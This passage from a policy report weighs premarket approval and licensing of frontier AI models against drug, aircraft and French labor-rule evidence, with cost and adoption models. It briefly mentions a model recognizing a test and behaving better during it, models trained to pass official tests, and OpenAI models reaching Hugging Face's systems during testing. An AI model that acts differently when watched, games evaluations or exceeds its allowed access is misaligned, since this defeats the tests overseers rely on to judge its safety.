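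There is less evidence for the benefits of greater trust in approved products than for the costs of approval. In figures from Grabowski and colleagues, average yearly sales per new drug rose from about $1.7 million for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71. Greater trust could explain the rise, but so could higher fixed costs, which make drugs with small markets unprofitable. Total sales of new drugs still fell by about 40% because only a third as many were introduced. For the devices that Rogers studied, market entry and innovation increased after the FDA relaxed its review, so lower costs probably mattered more than any loss of trust.

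The trust effect may be weaker still for AI, because it depends on what buyers fear. A hospital might well pay more for a model that an agency had checked for medical errors, but it has little reason to pay more for safeguards that stop strangers from using the model to design pathogens, which mostly protect other people. Developers who must get approval because of catastrophic risks could therefore bear the costs of drug-style regulation without gaining much demand, unless fear of a disaster was keeping customers away from AI altogether.

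Carpenter and colleagues also assume that the experiments are unbiased and that nobody can anticipate the results. A developer that trains its AI model on the questions in an official test violates this assumption, and buyers learn very little from the good results. Carpenter and colleagues leave out some of the costs of approval, and they warn that their own model does not by itself justify an agency like the FDA for other products.

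### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would work poorly for frontier models. The product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain and can spread beyond the user, and many companies share the work of building and running a model. They did not rule out approval, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

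A drug on sale has the same formula as the drug in the trial, whereas an AI model can change after its approval. A regulator could require a new approval for every change, which would be slow and expensive, or approve a range of changes in advance, as the EU's AI Act allows for high-risk systems. Advance approval works for changes the developer can plan, but not for what customers do with the model afterwards.

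The FDA also evaluates a drug as a treatment for particular conditions, so it can weigh the side effects against a known benefit. A regulator of general-purpose models would have to weigh many uses at once, and if a model's weights were open, it could not limit its approval to the safe uses.

*Certified Safe* (2024) argues for approval but bases its plan mainly on the certification of aircraft by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It would work like this:

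1. Before training, the developer gets an authorization based on a timetable, a forecast of the model's abilities, and safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for release and for monitoring afterwards.

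Aircraft are a better comparison than drugs for AI models in one respect, because an airliner has to cope with many situations and regulators divide its safety into separate requirements. But engineers know what makes a wing break and can load one in a workshop until it does, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a language model dangerous. *Certified Safe* lists choosing requirements and designing reliable experiments among the five major challenges.

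It also cites the excellent safety record of American airlines. Pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation contributed much to that record, as did certification. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes abroad in 2018 and 2019 before regulators grounded it.

The history of drugs is a good reply to some of these doubts, because it shows that even a crude test can save lives. Elixir Sulfanilamide, the medicine that prompted the 1938 law, killed more than 100 people because it contained a chemical used as antifreeze. Its maker had checked its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. A basic toxicity test before sale would have prevented the deaths. A basic test could also catch an AI model that readily gives a novice working instructions for a weapon.

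### How good a test has to be

A clinical trial supports a quantitative statement about risk. If n patients take a drug and none suffers a certain harm, the true rate of that harm is below 3/n with roughly 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure therefore suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000.

The same formula is much less reassuring for AI. If a model gives 30,000 harmless answers in a row, the rate of harmful ones is probably below 1 in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still give up to 10,000 harmful answers daily. The formula also holds only if the test questions resemble real use, and attackers look for unusual questions that produce harmful answers. A model might also recognize a test and behave better during it, which a drug can't do.

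In the closest equivalent to a clinical trial, researchers would randomly give some novices access to a model and compare their success at a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with that of novices without access. This would measure the added risk at issue in S. 5616. If 10% succeeded without the model and 15% with it, researchers would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A developer would struggle to recruit them and finish the trial within the 45-day period in Warner's AI Safety Board bill.

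Two episodes from 2026 show the limits of testing before release. Officials acted against Anthropic's Fable 5 over a jailbreak finding when the model was already on the market, so either the earlier checks had missed the weakness or Anthropic had judged it acceptable. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems during a test, so the testing itself created a danger. But a regulator would need to know how often tests are wrong, and two cases are too few to estimate that.

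Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. It flags 16 dangerous models and 196 safe ones, so a flagged model has a 7.5% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.5% for a model that passes.

Whether this test is good enough depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, the possible harm was $10 billion and the lost benefits were $500 million, so the government should block any model with more than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. It should therefore block the flagged models, even though 92% of them are safe. If the harm were only $1 billion, the limit would rise to 33%, and the same test would not justify blocking any model. An imperfect test can be good enough to decide approval when the possible harm is very large, but only if someone knows roughly how often the test fails.

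The FDA collects reports of injuries and deaths from medical devices after they go on sale, so researchers like Rogers can compare these reports with the agency's decisions. To make the same comparison, an AI regulator would need similar records of incidents and the results of each model's pre-release tests. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents and their own risk assessments, so a government could start collecting this evidence before deciding whether to require approval.

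## Likely effects on competition and innovation in AI

A developer usually has to decide whether to build a model before knowing whether officials will approve it. An approval rule adds a fixed cost to the project, delays the model's release and creates a risk of refusal.

### When a new model is worth building

Suppose a model costs D to develop and F to bring into compliance. If the developer could release it immediately, it would be worth V, the present value of all its later profits before those two costs. Each month of waiting destroys a share d of that value, the review takes T months, and officials approve the model with probability p. A developer that cares only about expected profit goes ahead if

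p × V × (1 − d)^T > D + F

The smallest market worth entering is therefore

V = (D + F) / (p × (1 − d)^T)

Without the rule, it is just D. The table assumes a fixed cost of $500,000 (as in the earlier start-up example), a 45-day wait, a loss of 5% of the model's value per month and a 10% risk of refusal.

| Development cost (smallest market without the rule) | Fixed cost only | Wait only | Refusal risk only | All three |
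|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.5 million | $1.08 million | $1.11 million | $1.8 million |
| $10 million | $10.5 million | $10.8 million | $11.1 million | $12.6 million |
| $1 billion | $1.0005 billion | $1.08 billion | $1.11 billion | $1.2 billion |

Delay and the risk of refusal increase the market size every project needs by the same percentage. The fixed cost of approval increases it by 50% for the cheapest project and by 0.05% for the most expensive. Small firms may also face longer waits and more refusals, since in medical device review, experienced manufacturers get through faster.

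The timing of a refusal matters too. Under most of the American proposals, officials would decide after training, when the developer has already spent D. If they gave a binding answer before training, a refused developer would lose only F, and the condition would become

p × (V × (1 − d)^T − D) > F

The smallest market that would justify the $10 million project would fall from $12.6 million to $11.4 million. But officials cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they would have to base an early decision on the developer's plans and forecasts.

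The condition assumes that a refusal is final. A developer that can repair its model and apply again, as companies do in China, faces a longer wait but a smaller risk of losing everything. The condition also holds V constant, although approval could raise V by making customers trust the model or by keeping rivals out.

### Growing past a threshold

An exemption for small firms removes F, the wait and the refusal risk for anyone below the line. It also gives them a reason to stay there. Suppose a law exempts developers with up to $50 million in yearly revenue, and a developer keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. At the line it earns $10 million. Just above it, the developer pays $500,000 and loses 45 days of sales, so with revenue R its profit is

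0.2 × R × (1 − 45/365) − $500,000

The revenue a developer earns above $50 million exceeds the law's $10 million cost only when total revenue passes about $60 million. A developer that expects to reach $55 million would therefore do better to stop at $50 million. If the law imposed only the fixed cost, growth would pay once revenue passed $52.5 million, so most of the problem comes from the wait for approval.

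France has for decades imposed extra labor rules on companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen followed 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007 and used patents to measure innovation. Larger firms were generally more likely to patent, but the share of patenting firms dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

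Firms near the threshold might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the rule, so the economists also looked at what happened when a firm's export markets grew. This growth normally led firms to patent more, but it had much less effect on firms just below the threshold, which is stronger evidence that the rule itself discouraged them.

The economists' model explains why the effect is so concentrated. It treats the rule as a tax τ on profit that applies to all of a firm's product lines once it has n of them. Compared with a small firm far from the threshold, innovation per product line is

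- (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)) times as high in a firm above the threshold
- (1 − τn)^(1/(η − 1)) times as high in a firm one product line below it

Here η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. With the estimated tax of 2.6%, an η of 1.5 and a threshold of about 14 product lines, innovation per line is 5% lower above the threshold and about 60% lower just below it. A firm just below the threshold innovates so little because one more successful product would trigger the tax on all its other products.

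Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rule reduced total French innovation by 5.7% and welfare by at least 2.2%, without counting any benefits to workers. Most of the loss came from larger firms innovating less, because they do most of the research. The rule deterred only small improvements. Firms that expected to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to aim for a breakthrough that would take them well past it.

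An AI developer could respond to a compute threshold in much the same way. It could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to stay under a limit of 10^26, or build a model far above the limit to make the cost of approval worthwhile. A developer that stayed below the limit would have a strong reason to get more capability out of each operation. That would be useful innovation, but it would also produce more capable models that no official has to examine.

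The French figures do not apply directly to AI developers, because hiring a fiftieth employee brings permanent duties, whereas a developer can choose the size of each training run. A threshold of $140 million in computing costs also affects far fewer firms than a threshold of 50 employees.

### Do large companies want a barrier?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A few companies that each stand to gain millions will pay for lobbying, while customers who each lose a few dollars will not. He considered control over the entry of new competitors one of the most valuable things a government can give an industry. One of his examples was the American airline regulator, which had not admitted any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

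A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a market brings in $100 million, shared equally among the firms in it, and each firm spends $18 million to compete. The market can support five firms, each making a profit of $2 million. If a license adds $4 million to each firm's costs, all five would lose $2 million, so one leaves. The other four then take in $25 million each, spend $22 million and make a profit of $3 million, while their customers have one fewer supplier.

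Critics quickly suspected this motive when Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the lobbying "can be seen as regulatory capture". They feared that licensing would give AI companies even more influence, because they could dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argued that licensing only the most powerful systems would be especially inadequate.

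Groups with no models to sell also supported licensing. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organization Encode Justice backed a tiered federal license like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. Their support shows that people can want licensing for reasons other than limiting competition, but it does not show why established AI companies wanted it. Those companies could have been trying to keep out competitors or to prevent a disaster.

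### What the companies asked for in 2025 and 2026

The companies' later positions are a better test of whether they saw licensing mainly as a profitable barrier to entry. If they had, they would probably have kept asking for it once Congress began to write bills, but by May 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman was asking the Senate for regulation that would not slow the industry down. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy statements of five large developers.

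| Company | Who would decide on a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test models and block any with a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with random assignment as one option |
| OpenAI | A federal center would test models; OpenAI does not address whether it could stop a release | Independent audits |
| Google | The developer would certify itself to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Yearly audits, which would at first check whether the company followed its own process |
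| Microsoft (2023 plan) | A regulator would license the model and the data centers used for training | Testing as part of the license |
| Meta | The developer; the government would get partly trained models and technical help during training | None mentioned |

Only Microsoft's plan, from 2023, includes a license. Meta rejected review before release and warned that a delay, "even by a month", could lose the United States its lead. The companies therefore do not share a plan to keep newcomers out through licensing, which is evidence against the simplest version of the charge of regulatory capture.

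The evidence better supports a milder claim, that each company asks for rules that suit its own business. The audits Google proposes would start with a standard that the audited company had written. Microsoft owns many large data centers and could get them licensed more easily than a small cloud company could. Meta's plan would let it release a model whenever it liked. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, Anthropic's proposals would also help the company consolidate its advantages and show investors that it leads in safety.

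Anthropic's plan is the hardest to classify. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) aims these duties at the companies building the most capable models. Small application developers would pay nothing, but a newcomer trying to join the leading group would have to bear the cost. However, a system for assigning evaluators would stop Anthropic from picking a lenient one, and a company that cared only about its own profits would be unlikely to propose that.

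Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, promised the plan "substantial financial backing". The bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress was weaker, because the government would have had to persuade a court before blocking a model. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that the leak put a company with a reputation for promoting safety on the defensive. Here the worry was that a large developer would weaken the rules, a form of capture that does not depend on keeping competitors out.

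Companies may also want rules because they dislike unpredictable government. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out any reading that would authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. Within days, the administration nevertheless forced two Anthropic models off the market. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed deregulation now called the crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A published rule with a deadline makes p and T in the entry condition easier to estimate, which would benefit both established companies and start-ups.

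Industry groups also opposed some of the proposed rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labor groups objected to the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026. Legislators can guard against capture without knowing anyone's motives if they ask whether each clause makes the product safer or only makes it harder to compete. A requirement to test whether a model can help with pathogens passes that check more easily than a rule that gives applicants credit for their resources and reputation, as the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have done.

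### Fewer developers and shared weaknesses

A licensing requirement could reduce competition even if nobody intended it to. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that less competition would make AI more dangerous in some ways. If thousands of apps run on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can attack all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, someone it wrongly rejects may be turned away by all of them. A few developers would also decide what chatbots may say, and could influence the opinions of millions of users.

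If licensing reduced the number of AI models, more employers could end up using the same one and rejecting the same good applicants. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If five employers use five models whose mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. Real models make similar mistakes because developers train them on similar data, so using different models helps less than in this example. A license for frontier models would still let companies build many specialized hiring tools, but those tools could share mistakes if they all depended on the same few approved models.

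*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar conclusion about market concentration from evidence on other licensed industries. It cites an estimate that the median new drug costs $1.141 billion to bring to market, and a study that found new kinds of high-risk medical device faced meaningful competition only from established companies. The drug figure includes research that companies would have to do under any law, so it greatly overstates the barrier that approval creates.

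Occupational licensing provides evidence on how licensing affects entry. Guha and colleagues cite a 2015 White House report that found lower employment in licensed occupations, and research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state licenses health care occupations. Other studies found that quality of care improved when states licensed previously unregulated health occupations. Some evidence suggests that tightening existing requirements brings smaller gains in quality, which is an argument for a basic safety test over a long list of requirements.

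The FDA's record with medical AI is more encouraging. The agency authorized 64 AI devices in 2018 and 221 in 2023, and the total had reached 950 by August 2024. As with China's filings, nobody knows how many devices there would have been without the review. Each of these products also has a defined medical use, which a general-purpose model lacks. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with car safety, where crash tests can imitate accidents on real roads.

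The FDA has also looked for a way to avoid reviewing every update. Under a "predetermined change control plan", a device maker can get limited future updates approved along with the original product. The plan would not cover a change in the kind of hospital or patient. A similar plan for a language model could let a developer fix security flaws without a new review, which would reduce the cost and delay for later versions.

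Legislators could also license only dominant companies, which would exempt newcomers. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed this in 2023 for large technology platforms, including generative AI. Market power is a sensible test for competition law but a poor one for dangerous abilities. Guha and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a license based on the number of users would not have covered it at the time of the release.

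### Enforcement as training gets cheaper

Kapoor and Narayanan objected mainly that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. Falcon, one of the best open models in 2023, was trained on 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's listed prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, the computing would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, though large customers usually pay less. Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million.

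The cost of training a model to a given level of ability also falls quickly. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same accuracy became 44 times cheaper, with the cost halving about every 15 months. At that pace, an ability that costs $140 million to train today would cost about $9 million in five years. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that licensing could provide a delay of a few years at most, and that even this delay would require extensive government surveillance of data centers.

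A delay of a few years could still help a great deal, because companies could repair vulnerable software and governments could prepare for new biological threats. A law could also cover only the most advanced models at any given time, so that officials only have to watch the few developers who can afford the largest training runs. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that this might be more feasible. But such a law would leave the dangerous abilities of older models unregulated once many people could afford them, so it would work only if society had used the time to adapt.

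Critics of licensing argue that it would concentrate the AI market and that developers would not obey it. Although a rule that nobody obeys cannot concentrate the market, both claims can be true if the rule stops small companies that obey the law but fails to stop criminals. This would be the worst result for safety and competition. It is most likely if the threshold is low enough to cover many small developers, and least likely for training runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and are hard to hide.

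Guha and colleagues also questioned whether a license would target the right thing. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had helped students without scientific training identify possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered substantially similar pointers, and suggested that it might be better to intervene at laboratories and suppliers of raw materials. They tested the ChatGPT of that time, so their comparison is weak evidence about the models of 2026. But their argument about suppliers still holds, because a check on orders for dangerous DNA would work whichever model the customer had used.

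### Open weights and foreign models

Open-weight developers can pay for tests as other developers do, but they cannot meet a licensing condition that depends on controlling the model after release, however much they spend.

| Condition for approval | Can an open-weight developer meet it? |
|---|---|
| Test the model with its safeguards removed | Yes |
| Keep dangerous material out of the training data | Yes, though someone could add it later by fine-tuning |
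| Watch for misuse and ban the users responsible | No, except on its own service |
| Repair a flaw found after release | Only in a new version; old copies keep the flaw |
| Shut the model down in an emergency | No |

A law that required every condition in the table would in effect ban open weights, because p would be zero for them. Congress could instead set a stricter test before release. For example, official testers could spend $100,000 trying to fine-tune dangerous abilities into the model, and refuse approval if they succeeded. Developers could run the same test beforehand. However, fewer models would pass as they become more capable.

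Refusing to license an open model would also affect companies that never apply for a license. A start-up that now adapts a downloaded model would have to rent one from a large laboratory, which could raise prices or compete with the start-up. For many small firms, losing open models would be a bigger barrier than their own compliance costs. Guha and colleagues add that open access helps outsiders find and fix flaws.

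Large companies have also defended open models. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google joined a July 2026 statement endorsing them. In its 2023 plan, Microsoft acknowledged an unresolved tension between openness and security. Bolt (2026) reported in *America's Biggest Tech Companies Just Asked Washington, DC* that leading American AI firms had urged the government to keep the market free and competitive, partly to counter China.

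Foreign models limit how much one country's licensing can achieve. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. Suppose American officials refuse to license an open model for a year, and a foreign developer publishes an equally dangerous one after three months. The refusal protects the public for three months but keeps the American developer off the market for twelve. If the foreign model took nine months to arrive, the same refusal would protect the public for nine months, with no additional delay for the American developer.

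A law could reduce the harm of refusing to approve a model by requiring officials to reconsider once people can download an equivalent one. S. 5616 instead disregards the help that people can already get from other covered models, so it could leave American developers blocked long after a refusal had stopped protecting the public.

The three-month figure assumes that foreign developers progress independently. If they depend on following American work, as Green-Lowe argued Chinese developers do, a refusal would slow them too and protect the public for longer.

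A national rule would still influence law-abiding users, because the government could forbid hospitals, banks and its own contractors to use unapproved foreign weights, and most of them would obey. This would reduce accidents and discrimination. It would do very little to stop a criminal group from downloading the model at home or running it abroad. Licensing is therefore weakest against deliberate misuse of open models, although fear of such misuse is one of the main reasons for proposing it. Guha and colleagues expected evasion abroad to remain a problem even if American allies adopted similar rules, because software is much harder to control than the chips it runs on.

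### When slower adoption is better

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) showed that society can gain from adopting a powerful technology slowly, even if the technology raises economic growth. The discussion so far has left out this possible gain by counting every delay as a loss.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to go back. Nobody knows at first whether the disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely. If the two technologies suit a sector equally well, the sector should switch when

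N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the immediate gain, where O and N are the sector's output with the old and new technologies. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then occur, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket contains the lost output and the lasting damage, where δ is the damage per unit of output, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

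In the economists' example, the probability of a disastrous technology starts at 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability has fallen to about 8%. The formula then gives these shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Time without a disaster | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
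|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 20 years | 3% | 5% |
| 30 years | 29% | 14% |
| All sectors switch after | about 40 years | almost 60 years |

The old technology grows at 2% a year in both cases. The better technology should eventually spread more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little when the benefits keep growing for decades.

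Private companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector could correct this if the government knew the damage in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also considered a simpler policy that lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and makes high-risk sectors wait. They saw this as support for the approach of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI by its use.

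The case for approving a model before its release is less direct. One release makes a general-purpose model available to every sector at once, so an approval rule would delay harmless uses along with dangerous ones. The case is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. If no sector could switch back, the share of sectors that should have adopted the slower-growing technology after 30 years would fall from 29% to 7%.

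The long delays in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depend heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. In practice, developers have discovered many weaknesses only after release, so a ban on use could also stop the learning that is supposed to justify the ban. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use in a few sectors might be valuable as an experiment, and that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse in some other way.

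In the model, the new technology also improves at a fixed rate, however few customers it has. Real developers pay for research with revenue and investment, so a delay would probably slow later improvements. The model also leaves out foreign competitors. A country that waited 40 years while others adopted the technology could suffer the damage and miss the benefits. The model is a good reason to take the value of waiting seriously, but not to treat its timetable as a forecast for AI.

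A rule can also change what developers work on. If approval depends on resistance to jailbreaks, developers will spend more on that problem, and some of their discoveries will help everyone. The same rule could lead them to train models just to pass the official tests.

### Measured effects and predictions

Nobody has measured how premarket approval of frontier models affects market entry in the United States or Europe, because neither has such a rule. The evidence for the main effects comes from other products or from theory.

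| Effect | What researchers have measured | What remains a prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and compliance costs deter small firms | More entry after the FDA relaxed its device rules; fewer new apps after the GDPR | How many AI developers would give up |
| Firms avoid growing past a threshold | Less patenting just below 50 employees in France | Whether developers would hold back training runs or revenue |
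| The risk of refusal deters investment | Little that separates it from cost and delay | Most of the effect |
| Established companies gain when rivals leave | Limited competition for some new medical devices | Whether a license would reduce the number of frontier developers |
| Slower adoption raises welfare | Nothing directly | The whole effect |

The European surveys of 2025 recorded what companies expected to pay, which is weaker evidence than a count of companies that entered or left.

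Europe could soon provide a better test of the threshold effect. Since August 2025, developers there have had extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Researchers could count the models just below and just above that threshold, before and after the duties began. An unusual cluster just below it would suggest that developers were limiting training compute to avoid the duties, much as French firms stayed at 49 employees. The count would be reliable only if developers disclosed their training compute, and those trying to stay under the threshold might have the most reason to keep it secret.
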